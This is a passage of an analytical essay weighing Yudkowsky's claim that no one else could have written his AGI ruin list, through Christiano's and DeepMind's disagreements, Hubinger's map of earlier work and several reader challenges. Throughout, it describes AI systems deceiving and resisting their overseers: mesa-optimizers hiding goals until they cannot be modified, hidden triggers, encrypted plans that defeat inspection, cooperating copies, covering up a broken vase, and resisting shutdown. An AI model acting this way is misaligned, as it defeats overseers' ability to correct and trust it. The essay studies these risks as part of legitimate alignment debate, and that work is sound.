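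Yudkowsky does encourage people to disagree with him. One commenter under Christiano's post mentioned having privately written down disagreements with the list and being pleased that many matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" and said that people who think they have solutions should talk. When the researcher Evan Hubinger offered five more difficulties, Yudkowsky was also encouraging, though he said he had been trying to list more central ones.

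That remark about centrality shows how Yudkowsky's practice differs from his defenders' reply. They say a researcher can pass by producing different difficulties, but he evidently also wants them to be ones he considers central. He may be right to want this, since a person who notices only trivial problems is not much use. But Christiano, who can also produce difficulties, disagrees with him about which ones matter. Christiano thinks the half of ARC's difficulties that the list lacks are, if anything, more important than those it includes, because they bear more directly on realistic strategies.

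Later events have not made it easier to leave Christiano out. In April 2026, a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argued that nobody had predicted the course of AI precisely, but that Christiano had come closer than Yudkowsky.

### Eight opinions from DeepMind

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, collected the views of eight members of its alignment team in August 2022. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, she reports their opinions of each point anonymously. The team agreed most with nine points, disagreed most with four, and was most divided on sixteen.

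The members largely agreed with some of the most alarming points, including that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that corrigibility conflicts with single-minded pursuit of a goal. They disagreed most with the claims that survival requires one dramatic act to stop everybody else from building AGI and that a world on course to survive would already have a plan. They also rejected point 39, because most of them didn't think researchers needed to generate all the arguments themselves to make progress. One member found it "wild to imagine" that they did, and said every existing research field seemed to contradict the idea.

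The survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion. Some members rated Yudkowsky's original arguments and others rated short summaries, although all had read the list at some point. Krakovna notes that members often accepted a point as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the danger. She later wrote that she had hoped other groups would repeat the exercise, but apparently none did. Still, the members worked on the problem professionally and knew the list, and they neither accepted nor rejected it as a whole.

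Point 41 was among the sixteen points that most divided the group. One member mostly agreed with it, but thought that reading the list could be one of several things that together produce real alignment research. Another disagreed, saying they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had. That qualification exposes a weakness in the reply that the test measures generating, not agreeing, because people do not normally write out dangers they believe to be unreal. Someone who accepts two thirds of the list could at best have written that two thirds, however good they are at finding difficulties.

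Point 30, for example, is that no plan simple enough for people to check could be powerful enough to save the world. One DeepMind member rejected it because checking an answer is easier than producing one. That person would never have written point 30 unprompted. If an examiner takes off a mark for leaving it out, the test measures agreement. If the examiner doesn't, he must have decided that a competent person might reasonably reject point 30, and he would need to decide the same question for every other disputed point.

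### Who would get the wrong mark?

Yudkowsky's original evidence was that nobody else had published such a list, but by that standard people fail even if they were just too busy to write one. Christiano thinks the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching material, and not something other researchers should have prioritized. An examiner can avoid failing people for being busy by asking them directly, as Yudkowsky did two weeks after publishing the list, when he challenged readers to write out principles for a corrigible AI.

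Asking directly doesn't help people who can't write well. Mowshowitz thinks at most a handful of people in AI safety have written enough to have the necessary skill. He suspects that writing skill competes with skill in safety work, because learning to write takes a great deal of time. He also would not expect a list with "this level of ranting and contempt" to be well received from anybody else, while a more careful author would spend far longer on it and might make it worse. He says other people's silence is not good evidence either way, and he doesn't conclude that they could have written the list if they wrote better. An interview would be fairer to these people than an essay, since the examiner could ask what they meant.

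Specialists might also fail the test without deserving to. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that nobody expects researchers to have discovered climate change independently before they can help reduce it. This comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because he is also talking about noticing the difficulties that would defeat a solution. Most people would worry about a climate engineer who proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and never wondered how they might affect the rain. But the engineer would need to find the flaws in that one proposal, not list everything that could go wrong with the climate. Similarly, someone who builds tools for looking inside AI systems could be very good at seeing how those tools fail and have little to say about the other dangers.

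The test can also pass the wrong people. Suppose a careful researcher writes down eight difficulties, seven of them sound, and a crank writes down a hundred, ten of them sound. An examiner who counts sound answers will prefer the crank by ten to seven. Marking people down for bad answers would put the researcher far ahead, with 88% sound against the crank's 10%, but the examiner would then have to judge every item that either of them wrote. An original thinker's best ideas may look as strange as a crank's worst ones, and a specimen list helps least in judging such answers.

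Some people may deserve to pass and still be poor at solving the problem. Mowshowitz doubts that the "cynical old veterans" of point 37 are usually the ones who solve hard problems. He says they are good at explaining why a newcomer's ideas won't work, and often do so when the newcomer is on the right track. As a veteran player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, he says, he became much better at getting things right the first time but worse at truly innovating. He grants that alignment may call for this trade-off, since people may get only one chance. But a field that selected only for skill at finding faults might end up with few new ideas.

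### Which objections survive?

The reply that the test measures generating, not agreeing, defeats the objection that Yudkowsky is competent merely by definition. He could even fail his own test if the difficulties he lists turned out to be mostly unreal and somebody else's did not.

The distinction between generating and agreeing also helps against the complaints about one-way evidence and apparent consensus, but only if defenders accept that whoever passes the test is competent. Once they count Christiano as competent, they can't dismiss his 27 disagreements as a sign that he lacks the skill, or tell a newcomer that everyone who really understands alignment agrees with Yudkowsky. If they say the test measures generating but still treat Dai and Christiano as people who don't understand alignment, they are measuring agreement again.

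Saying that the test measures generating does not answer the objection about the judge, because somebody still has to decide which difficulties are real and which are central. Christiano argues that the list's choice of "important" ideas mostly reflects Yudkowsky's interests rather than objective fact. This goes too far, since Christiano is himself willing to call ARC's difficulties more important. The two men rank difficulties differently because they expect different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky's point 10 is about training a system in safe conditions and relying on its good behaviour to carry over to dangerous ones. If developers have to make that leap, it is one of the most serious problems in the field. Christiano expects them to keep training systems as those systems gradually become more intelligent, with no single large leap. One of the DeepMind members likewise asked why anyone would rely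 on the leap when they could train the system in the dangerous conditions to do what they want. If they are right, a researcher who leaves out point 10 has not made a serious omission.

An examiner therefore needs a forecast of how AI will develop before marking anyone's answers. Christiano suggests a way to proceed without trusting either side's forecast. He says two mathematicians with different intuitions about a theorem should settle the matter by the ordinary rules of proof, however reliable each one's intuitions have been in the past. He wants Yudkowsky to do the equivalent by arguing more carefully or making predictions that turn out better than other people's. He also doubts that Yudkowsky could pass an "ideological Turing test", which means describing his opponents' view so well that they would take him for one of them. His opponents would mark the test, so Yudkowsky could not certify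 himself. But passing would show only that he understood their view, and he could still be right that they had missed the most important difficulties.

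## Had other researchers already written the list?

Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI when Yudkowsky published the list, thought he and a few colleagues had already written nearly all of it. In a comment under the forum copy, he called the complaint that somebody else should have written it "a ridiculously unfair criticism". He argued that anyone who writes an overview of AI safety has to leave things out and will keep what they think is most important, so no two overviews cover quite the same topics. He also thought many of the list's points were replies to particular bad plans, and that there are far too many such plans for anyone to have answered them all in advance.

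Hubinger then went further, saying he was confident that he, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in the list. Ngo was then a researcher at OpenAI, and Garrabrant was a mathematician at MIRI. Hubinger gave references, so readers can check this claim.

### Hubinger's map of earlier work

Hubinger went through points 1 to 36, which cover strategy and the technical difficulties, and cited earlier writing for all of them except 11 and 34. He described those two as replies to bad plans. He said the same of point 4, though he also listed it among the points Ngo had covered. Another commenter thought this description of point 4 was too dismissive, because the point includes the important argument that an agreement among powerful actors not to build AGI only postpones the deadline.

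Hubinger cited Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a series of essays on why people might lose control to AI, for the claims that AI can go far beyond human ability and may do so quickly. He cited ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge for two points about the unreliability of human feedback. The idea that a design may work only until the system becomes more capable came from Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018).

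Hubinger relied most on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper he wrote with Garrabrant and three others. Training is a search for a system that scores well, and the paper is about what happens if that search finds a system that does its own searching. Hubinger and his co-authors call such a system a mesa-optimizer. Its goal may differ from the one its trainers had in mind, and if it understands its situation, it may behave well just to stop them from changing it. He cited this paper for ten of the 36 points, in whole or in part.

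By a rough count, he had written or helped to write the sources for about two-thirds of the points. This is understandable, since he knew his own work best, but he was also looking for matches with the list open in front of him, and an author rereading an old paragraph can find ideas in it that no other reader would. To his credit, he checked a random sample. He drew three numbers between 1 and 36 and got 32, 34 and 15. Since 34 was one of his bad plans, he drew again and got 14. He then quoted the earlier passages so that readers could compare them with Yudkowsky's. The passage for point 32 came from his own *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020).

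### Three passages compared

| Point | Yudkowsky in 2022 | Earlier passage | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | An AGI may first seriously consider killing and replacing its programmers when it is already able to do it. | *Risks from Learned Optimization*: a deceptive system may watch for signs that nobody can modify it any more, such as a good chance to act against its programmers. | Close |
| 15 | Fast gains in ability are likely, and may break many of the conditions for alignment at the same time. | *AGI safety from first principles*: AI may go quickly from human level to far beyond it, which would leave people less able to react. | Half |
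| 32 | Words expose only the surface of human thought, so imitating them probably can't produce a powerful system unless it contains an intelligence that has figured people out. | *An overview of 11 proposals*: imitating human language will probably be competitive for tasks such as decision-making, though not for fine motor control. | Same question, different answer |

The passages on point 14 describe nearly the same danger. Hubinger and his co-authors describe a system that already has its own aims and hides them until its makers can no longer interfere. Yudkowsky's AGI also turns on its makers once it expects to win, but his scenario doesn't require it to have plotted beforehand. In the list, he writes that it first evaluates the option "for real" at that moment. Researchers who learned to catch deception in weak systems would get some warning of Hubinger's danger but perhaps none of Yudkowsky's.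 Yudkowsky also argues that training against the behaviour in a toy setting would produce only patches that later break, and the passage Hubinger quoted doesn't cover that.

Ngo's passage covers the first half of point 15. He points out that game-playing systems such as AlphaGo went rapidly from strong amateur to superhuman play, and that AIs may speed up AI research once they do most of it. He concludes that people will have less time to react, whereas Yudkowsky worries that many safeguards will fail at once. These are different problems, though fast progress could cause both. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution, in which contraception and much other technology arrived in one burst and broke many of the assumptions that had tied human behaviour to reproduction.

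On point 32, Yudkowsky and Hubinger both ask whether imitating human language could produce a powerful system, but Hubinger is much more hopeful that it could. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's view "fairly plausible" but not at all obvious. He suggests something like a 50-50 chance that imitating human thought will be economically competitive when AI begins to transform the world. Two of the four people Hubinger named had therefore thought about this difficulty and disagreed with Yudkowsky about it. They would get credit for this point if the test only required noticing the difficulty, but not if it required reaching Yudkowsky's conclusion.

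A commenter who compared the passages came to similar conclusions. The commenter had little objection to Hubinger's matches for 14 and 15, though the quotation from Ngo seemed not to connect fast progress with the difficulty of alignment. On 32, the commenter thought Hubinger was "quite off the mark", because his passage leaves out the argument that strong imitation requires dangerous thinking. The commenter still felt that Yudkowsky was getting closer to the truth than everyone else, and that nobody else had explained so clearly and frankly why the likely course of events looks doomed.

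Three points are too small a sample to show how good the whole map is. If one in ten of Hubinger's matches were bad, a check of three would find exactly one bad match about 24% of the time. If half were bad, the chance would be about 38%. So one bad match among the three should make a reader only slightly more suspicious of the rest.

### How similar should two lists be?

A simple calculation illustrates Hubinger's argument about selection. In March 2019 Wei Dai, who later told Yudkowsky that he had made a similar list, posted *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* on LessWrong. A commenter there guessed that people could already imagine about 100 ways for AI to fail. Suppose that there are exactly 100 difficulties, all equally important, and that two authors each choose 36 at random. Each of the first author's choices has a 36% chance of being among the second author's, so on average they will share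 36 × 0.36, or about 13. The chance that they choose the same 36 is about one in 2 × 10²⁷, so on these assumptions even two very competent authors would almost certainly write different lists.

Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that all difficulties are equally important. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 are so central that every competent author includes them, and that two authors each choose their other 16 at random from the remaining 80. Their lists would then share 20 + (16 × 16)/80 difficulties on average, or about 23. If they had worked separately, that overlap would be good evidence that competent people recognise a common core, but we still could not conclude anything from the absence of an identical list.

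The overlap will be much larger when a single list is compared with everything a field has published, as Hubinger did. If researchers had together described 90 of the 100 difficulties, about 32 of any 36 chosen at random would already be in print. His map is therefore good evidence that the field knew most of the difficulties, but much weaker evidence that any one researcher could have written the list, since he needed more than a dozen pieces of writing to assemble the map.

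Dai's list is a better comparison, because one person wrote it. He named more than twenty sources of risk and said he had spent "a couple of hours" on the list. The risks include races that leave too little time for safety work, wrongly learned goals, a supposedly corrigible AI that turns out not to be corrigible, and an apparently aligned AI that stops being aligned when circumstances change. All of these closely resemble points on Yudkowsky's list. Dai also included philosophical errors, committing too early to one idea of what is good, and the gradual loss of human influence, which are not on Yudkowsky's list. He said little about how hard it is to see what an AI is thinking, which Yudkowsky covers in several points.

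Dai would get a respectable score for naming difficulties but a very low one for explaining why each is hard to overcome, because most of his entries are a single phrase. Yudkowsky might also score poorly on explanation. Christiano says that Yudkowsky's list mainly collects points people had made before, but also that Yudkowsky and people who share his views mostly haven't published their arguments in a form that others can examine carefully. Both can be true, because an idea can be in print for years before anyone argues for it properly. Hubinger matched ideas, and his map would probably have more gaps if he had tried to match arguments.

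Dai ended his introduction by asking whether he had missed anything important. Michael Cohen suggested that nobody knew how to give an artificial agent any goal about the real world. In his comment, he imagined an indestructible magic box that displays the true amount of good in the world. Even with such a box, he argued, nobody could build an agent that increased the number instead of taking over the world and tampering with the cameras pointed at the display. This is very close to Yudkowsky's point 19, that no picture on a webcam can guarantee that the people outside its view are safe. Cohen also called this the most fundamental source of AI risk, and Yudkowsky later placed point 19 under the heading "Central difficulties". So at least one other person had described this difficulty and judged it central three years before Yudkowsky's list.

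Many people had also written longer arguments. The research group AI Impacts compiled a *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI*, which includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) and Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI (2021). A LessWrong commenter agreed with Hubinger that little in Yudkowsky's list was new, and thought its main value was that it put everything in one short document. The commenter took Yudkowsky's real complaint to be that nobody else seemed to be discovering new difficulties to add.

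### Five difficulties that Yudkowsky left out

Yudkowsky's reply to Hubinger fits that reading. He admitted that his "disorganized list sure wasn't complete" and invited Hubinger to name some foreseeable difficulties that he had left out. He offered bonus points for any that he hadn't invented himself. Hubinger said that was easy enough and gave five off the top of his head:

- **Hidden triggers.** Developers can look for inputs that make an AI misbehave and train it to stop, but checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. An AI might behave well until somebody shows it the factors of an enormous number. It can check them with one multiplication, while its developers can't work them out and so never find the input that sets it off.
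- **Encrypted plans.** Perfect tools for looking inside a finished AI might not be enough to verify that it is safe, unless researchers can also see how its developers trained it. A deceptive AI might influence its own training so that it ends up hiding its deception with cryptography.
- **Limits on inspection.** The mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no procedure can examine every possible program and always decide whether it will behave in some particular way. A general tool for picking out well-behaved AIs is therefore impossible. Hubinger noted a way round this, which is to look for some feature of the mechanism that guarantees the behaviour. Nobody can tell of every program whether it will ever send an email, but a program with no connection to a network certainly won't.
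- **Searches within searches.** Developers may favour AIs that work in a certain way, but an AI that searches for its own methods need not apply the same preference to what it finds. Christiano's example about rewarding quick answers is the same difficulty.
- **Cooperating copies.** Developers might try to make an AI care only about its current step, so that it has no reason to plan ahead. It could still deceive them if it cooperates with other versions of itself, with each playing a small part in a longer plan.

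A reader questioned whether encryption could hide anything from an inspector who could see the whole program, since the inspector could find the key or reject any AI that used encryption. The same reader then worked out why this fails. An AI could run the inspector's tool on itself and use encryption only if the tool reported that it didn't, so the tool would be wrong whatever it reported. This proves that no tool works on every conceivable program. The proof doesn't show how likely developers are to produce such an AI, which we would need to know to judge how much the difficulty matters.

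### Who decides what is central?

Yudkowsky urged Hubinger to turn the five difficulties into a post and to keep adding to them "for literally as long as you can". He added that he had been trying, to a noticeable extent, to list difficulties "more central than those". He thought many people would benefit from reading a list of 100 noncentral ones.

The charge of circularity is strong here. Yudkowsky had asked for difficulties that weren't on his list, and Hubinger had supplied them without copying from it. This is what defenders mean when they say the test measures whether people can generate difficulties rather than whether they agree. But whether the answers were good enough then depended on how central they were, and Yudkowsky judged that himself, without giving a reason in his comment. Another commenter replied that people probably disagree about which difficulties are more central,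 and quoted Hubinger's remark that everyone who writes an overview chooses by personal belief.

Yudkowsky has a reasonable answer, because some difficulties do matter more than others, and a field that treated them all as equal would spend its money badly. A surveyor who reported a hundred squeaky floorboards but missed a crack in the foundations would be no use to a house buyer, even if every entry was correct. Yudkowsky had also published part of his ranking before Hubinger answered, since he had labelled some groups of difficulties central and others miscellaneous in the headings of his list.

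He left out a good argument for his verdict. His bar for success is low, and he isn't asking for "provable" alignment. Hidden triggers, encrypted plans and the limits on inspection all mean that developers can't have a guarantee, but a proof that certainty is impossible may not matter much if the aim is only to make survival reasonably likely.

Other parts of the list support Hubinger. Yudkowsky says that point 10 is enough to rule out many naive proposals, and point 16 entire categories of them. That suggests a difficulty is central if it defeats a whole family of plans, and Hubinger's five do quite well by this standard. For example, hidden triggers are a problem for any plan that relies on finding and training away bad behaviour, and cooperating copies are a problem for any plan that relies on making AIs short-sighted. Hubinger could also argue, as someone with a security mindset would,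 that missing guarantees matter a great deal if a deceptive AI is looking for the gap.

So two standards taken from Yudkowsky's own writing rank the same five difficulties differently. He could have reduced this problem by saying in advance what makes a difficulty central, preferably in terms that someone else could apply without knowing who wrote each answer. People would still argue about the results, but Hubinger could have used the stated standard to dispute the assessment of his answer.

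### Who prompted whom?

Yudkowsky can reply to Hubinger's map by saying that the earlier work was not independent of him. When he offered bonus points, he joked that most people may not realise "how much of this entire field is myself wearing various trenchcoats". This reply has some merit. Hubinger and Garrabrant both worked at MIRI, the institute he founded, and Christiano had been arguing with him for years. The commenter who found little new in the list remembered *Risks from Learned Optimization* as "prompted", and imagined Yudkowsky reading it and thinking that somebody had at last made "demons" respectable enough to publish. People around MIRI had used that word for unwanted searchers inside an AI before Hubinger and his co-authors renamed them.

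If that's right, the map is weaker evidence than it seems about whether anyone else could have found the difficulties alone. But the test is then also unfair to everyone who came into the field through Yudkowsky's writing. A researcher who read him at eighteen can't show that they would have found the same ideas without him, and that isn't evidence about their ability.

Yudkowsky's own independence is open to question too. The same commenter thought that his claim to have worked everything out from the "null string", with no outside prompting, didn't quite fit *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a series of posts from 2008 about how his views had changed. In it he says that when he was young he believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. He still hadn't seen the problem when he helped to found MIRI, so he would have failed his own test then. He could say that he changed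 his own mind, which would fit his claim. But his history also shows that somebody who fails the test at twenty may pass it a few years later, yet he has little hope for people who haven't yet seen the problem for themselves.

Yudkowsky narrowed the claim in reply, to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs". He said he had received many kinds of empirical information, including other people's observations. He also named five people who could count as having told him the subject was important: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the science writer Ed Regis, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and the philosopher Max More. But he said none of them had argued him out of anything. Drexler's influence is easy to see in the list, whose main example of how an AGI might kill everyone involves tiny self-copying machines.

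This distinction is fair, since being told that a subject matters is very different from being told the answers. But it should also apply to other people. If Vinge and Moravec could point Yudkowsky towards the subject without undermining his originality, Yudkowsky could have done the same for Hubinger. One would then have to ask, for each difficulty, who described it first and whether the next person had already seen it. Yudkowsky doesn't say in his reply whether any of Hubinger's five had earned the bonus points.

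People noticed the general danger before Yudkowsky was born in 1979. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Wiener's warning is an early form of the worry about wrongly specified goals, and Good's condition anticipates the problem of control. Neither man developed these remarks into a survey of what could go wrong. A commenter under Yudkowsky's list thought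 that early writers such as Turing were speculating about the fate of the universe, and that trying to plan a solution was "an additional act of audacity".

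## What happened when people were asked to produce difficulties themselves?

Old papers can show that a researcher once had an idea, but not what they could write on request. On 19 June 2022, two weeks after publishing his list, Yudkowsky set readers a test of this kind in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022). The top-rated comment under the list had said that many other people could have written it, and somebody had asked him why he never challenged them to. He said of such tests, "I don't really believe in them myself either". He thought they persuaded nobody, and he expected to fail many tests that other people built around something they found easy.

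If he is right about that, failing his test is weak evidence against anybody. One reader asked whether he still considered it important evidence that nobody had written the list before him.

### Safeguards for a limited AI

The "tag" was Yudkowsky's next turn in an online novel he was writing with a partner. In the novel, experts in an invented world called dath ilan have worked out emergency rules for building a limited AI that would carry out a single task without destroying the world. Yudkowsky wrote a 2,169-word draft of these rules in an afternoon. He planned to publish it in a day or so, and until then readers could try to write something better.

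Yudkowsky gave four examples of the kind of principle he wanted. A low-impact AI changes as little as possible beyond its task, and a shutdownable one lets people turn it off. A myopic AI cares only about the near future. Quantilization, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, means choosing at random among the better options instead of looking for the best one. He said that, as far as he knew, he had invented every principle of this kind except myopia and quantilization.

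This was not quite the test in point 41. Readers had to supply safeguards, not dangers, and someone can recognize a danger without knowing how to prevent it. They also had a subject and four examples to start from, so even an excellent entry couldn't show that its author would have thought of the problem unprompted.

More than a dozen people posted full lists or a few principles each. Most of those who said how long they took had spent between half an hour and two hours. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wrote 15 principles in about 40 minutes. They included a penalty for acquiring resources, hidden tripwires, small fast programs that watch for strange behaviour, and a separate system to translate the AI's reasoning for people. He thought a capable writer with help from GPT-3 could make the list ten times longer in a few days at most, but saw no point in doing it himself. One reply read,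 "Best list so far, imo; it's what to beat," which ranks Kulveit's list above the other entries but not above the one Yudkowsky was holding back.

One person thought Kulveit's entry was the best, but another reader objected to its third principle, which suggested an AI whose final goal is to stop existing, with completing its task as the simplest way to get there. The reader argued that a strong AI might prefer to destroy the world, so that nobody could ever rebuild the AI. Somebody else defended the idea by comparing the AI to a good teacher, who is glad when students no longer need one.

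Several people found the question unclear. One asked whether Yudkowsky wanted descriptions of how the AI should behave or techniques for the engineers who build it, since his examples seemed to include both. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who submitted one of the longest lists, said he didn't know what Yudkowsky usually meant by "corrigibility", or whether it was one coherent idea. He also left out every rule that amounted to not doing a particular stupid thing, so an examiner who noticed something missing from his list couldn't tell whether he had overlooked it or thought it too obvious to write down.

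The longest entry ignored most of the task on purpose. Its author assumed everybody else would write about the AI's internal workings, and so wrote about the equipment around it. The AI would run on special hardware and could not alter its own code. Three identical processors would have to agree on every message, and simple circuits would cut the power if anything looked odd. The author didn't think the idea of "aligning" an AGI made sense. This entry would score badly against an answer key full of internal safeguards, but it might be the most useful one to somebody who already had the other lists.

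### "A question of taste"

Christiano replied but did not submit an entry. He thought a list of principles was the wrong level for thinking about corrigibility, and he guessed that the result "will come down to a question of taste". He said he saw Yudkowsky's claim about the list of lethalities in much the same way.

He then offered an idea of his own. Suppose an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It could tell the owner, sweep up the pieces and say nothing, attempt a feeble cover-up that the owner would see through, or buy an identical vase and lie so well that the owner never finds out. An owner who can judge only by what he sees will rate the perfect cover-up highest, because he thinks nothing went wrong, followed by the honest report, the silence, and the feeble cover-up.

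Christiano concluded that the behaviours people rate highly fall into two groups with a gap between them. In one group people stay informed and in control, and in the other the AI has deceived or overpowered them completely. He thought this made corrigibility a natural category rather than an arbitrary one, which might help an AI learn it. He did not claim to know how to reliably keep an AI in the first group. Another commenter couldn't see how a small dip in the ratings between the groups would stop a powerful AI from moving to the second.

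Christiano had described a reason for hope and a serious difficulty, but had written almost nothing that an examiner could tick off against a list of principles. One commenter tried to connect the two approaches by suggesting that a good principle is something engineers can design that makes the gap harder to cross. Low impact would qualify, because an elaborate cover-up usually requires many changes to the world. An examiner who understood both men could credit Christiano this way, but it takes much more work than comparing headings.

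### The entries beside Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky published his 16 principles in the novel. David Udell (2022) reposted them that September in *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility*, which makes them easy to compare with the entries. The third entry in the table is by Lauro Langosco, a machine-learning researcher, who wrote it before reading the other comments and said most of it was obviously unoriginal.

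| Yudkowsky's principle | Kulveit | Wentworth | Langosco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild optimization: stop at an adequate solution | Included, with a note that others had mentioned it | No more optimization than the task needs | A 99% chance of finishing the task is enough |
| Legibility: operators can follow the AI's reasoning from inside | Readable messages between parts, and a translator | Reasoning in concepts that people use | People see plans and likely consequences before approving them |
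| Behaviorism: don't model other minds | Partly opposed: adds models of human approval and values | Don't reason about users, other people or powerful agents | Simulate other minds only as far as the task requires |
| Abortability: whatever the AI builds has an off-switch too | No equivalent | Don't avoid shutdown, and create no "children" | Don't prevent shutdown, and keep any new agents corrigible |
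| Separate questioners: a different part of the system checks plans for danger | Adversarial testing of plans | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Unpersonhood: no conscious experience | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent |

Langosco and Wentworth covered a good deal of Yudkowsky's answer. All three missed unpersonhood, but Yudkowsky included it because he thinks it would be wrong to create a conscious being for such a purpose, not because consciousness is unsafe. Few people would have thought a list of safety principles should include it.

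The clearest conflict is over simulation. Kulveit wanted the AI to be unsure whether it was in the real world or a simulated one, presumably so that it would behave well in case somebody was testing it. Yudkowsky's behaviorism principle is partly meant to stop the AI thinking about such things. He imagines an AI that suspects hostile aliens have built a box around it and changes its plans to suit them. Langosco also ruled out an AI that believes aliens are simulating it. Kulveit's safeguard therefore looks like a hazard on two of the other lists. An examiner marking it would have to decide which effect is stronger, and the lists don't contain enough argument to settle that.

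Some ideas match even though the plans behind them were very different. The hardware entry describes the risk that radiation might flip a single bit in a computer's memory, and proposes using three processors to catch the error. Yudkowsky worried that a cosmic ray might reverse the sign of an AI's goals, so that it pursued the worst outcome instead of the best. His solution was to never put people's full values into a hurriedly built AI, because a small error could make an AI with that knowledge pursue exactly what people dread.

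Another entrant suggested that an AI built for one task should be slow to learn unrelated ones. This is close to Yudkowsky's "domaining", the principle that the AI should work out only what its task requires. The entrant also proposed a way to measure it, which Yudkowsky's version lacks. Engineers would occasionally train a copy of the AI on small sets of dangerous tasks, watch how quickly it improved, and then discard what it had learned. The entrant wondered whether the idea was new, since the list of lethalities includes a similar remark about red and blue cars.

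Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, came closest to giving an outside verdict, in comments under Udell's post. He thought Yudkowsky's answer differed from Kulveit's and Wentworth's mostly in taste, and that none of the three was clearly better. He also thought Yudkowsky's answer was much less clearly fundamental than the list of lethalities. After talking to Yudkowsky, he wrote that the answer now seemed "pretty good and non-arbitrary", though taste still played a large part.

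Kwa may have learned the reasoning behind the principles. In that case, a list alone is a poor guide to what its author understands, and Kulveit's 40-minute list would probably also have looked better after a conversation with Kulveit, which Kwa doesn't mention having. It is also possible that an hour with a persuasive author makes any list seem less arbitrary.

### A false sum

In an earlier test, Yudkowsky asked only why it would be hard to make an AGI believe that 222 + 222 = 555.

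A good answer can start from ordinary arithmetic. An AGI that knows how to add will work out that 222 + 222 = 444. If it also believes that 222 + 222 = 555, it has to accept that 444 = 555, and subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111. It can then "prove" that a bridge needs 111 more bolts than it does. Its makers could try to treat the false sum as an exception, but a capable system would keep finding evidence against it whenever it counted things or checked its own work.

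Yudkowsky uses the same sum in point 24 of the list to explain why corrigibility is hard. He thinks that learning to pursue goals well includes learning to avoid being stopped, so training a system to accept shutdown would be like training a good calculator to get one sum wrong. The system might accept shutdown in situations like those it was trained on but resist it in others.

Anybody can check the arithmetic half of this answer, so the question is a better test than the June challenge. But a candidate who explains the arithmetic perfectly has shown only that isolated false beliefs are hard to maintain. To get full marks, the candidate might also have to accept the disputed claim that corrigibility resembles a false belief. If Christiano is right that there is a natural gap between keeping people informed and deceiving them, corrigibility may be more like a separate branch of mathematics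 than a mistake in arithmetic. Anyone who has read the list has also already seen the answer.

### Finding fault with OpenAI's plan

In December 2022, MIRI issued another challenge, this time for difficulties. OpenAI had published its approach to alignment, which was to train AI systems on human feedback, use them to help people judge other systems, and eventually have them do alignment research. Rob Bensinger wrote in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* that Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but strongly welcomed its publication. They were thinking of writing up their criticisms, and they asked readers to write their own first, uninfluenced by MIRI's, and try to make MIRI's superfluous.

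There was no fixed deadline. In a footnote, Soares called this a chance for readers to show that they "totally would have seen the issues" themselves. Yudkowsky also asked people to say so if they were repeating something they had heard from a MIRI person at a gathering. The June challenge had no such precaution.

One reader went further than Yudkowsky asked, posting a numbered list of criticisms after about two hours' work and then sorting them by origin. Three seemed to be the reader's own, and three were "pretty much direct ripoffs of MIRI arguments". The reader was unsure about the other seven, having read most of what MIRI had published and attended some events connected with it. The reader guessed that two or three of the seven might have occurred to somebody without MIRI's recent help. On that estimate, five or six of the thirteen were independent.

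Several of the criticisms are good, wherever they came from. The reader pointed out that OpenAI relied on assumptions about AI without saying how it would notice if they were false. An AI that could speed up alignment research would probably also speed up research on more powerful AI. And OpenAI did not say in the plan what it would do with an aligned AGI. The reader had also deleted one point at random, to argue that nobody should treat such lists as complete.

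Other people gave answers that would be hard to compare. One commenter pointed to three essays already written, on the limits of trial and error, on splitting hard problems into easy pieces, and on using one AI to control another. If the aim was to find people who see difficulties without being asked, these essays are better evidence than anything written for the occasion. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* is a long response that took about a week and thanks three people for comments, so it doesn't show what one person can do alone. Another entry, *OpenAI's alignment plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, says its thoughts came more from intuition than from impartial analysis, and complains that OpenAI wrote about research when it should have written about how people would survive AGI.

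The entrants also disagreed about how bad the plan was. A reader who went through it paragraph by paragraph thought it surprisingly good and somewhat plausible as a way to succeed, but raised the easily overlooked danger that a programmer might ask a language model for a highly convincing argument that AI is safe, and be convinced by it. If the model is good enough at persuasion, the programmer's new confidence is no evidence that AI is safe.

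In March 2023, Soares published *Deep Deceptiveness*, which he called a fragment of his own answer. He argued that developers might train an AI to avoid deceptive thoughts and still end up with a deceptive one. Deception is often useful, so a capable system might arrive at it through a series of steps that each look harmless. The two-hour list has no such point among those its author kept. That omission would count in MIRI's favour if this difficulty is central, but one difficulty from a fuller answer can't show how many of MIRI's criticisms the readers had anticipated.

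### Nobody marked the entries

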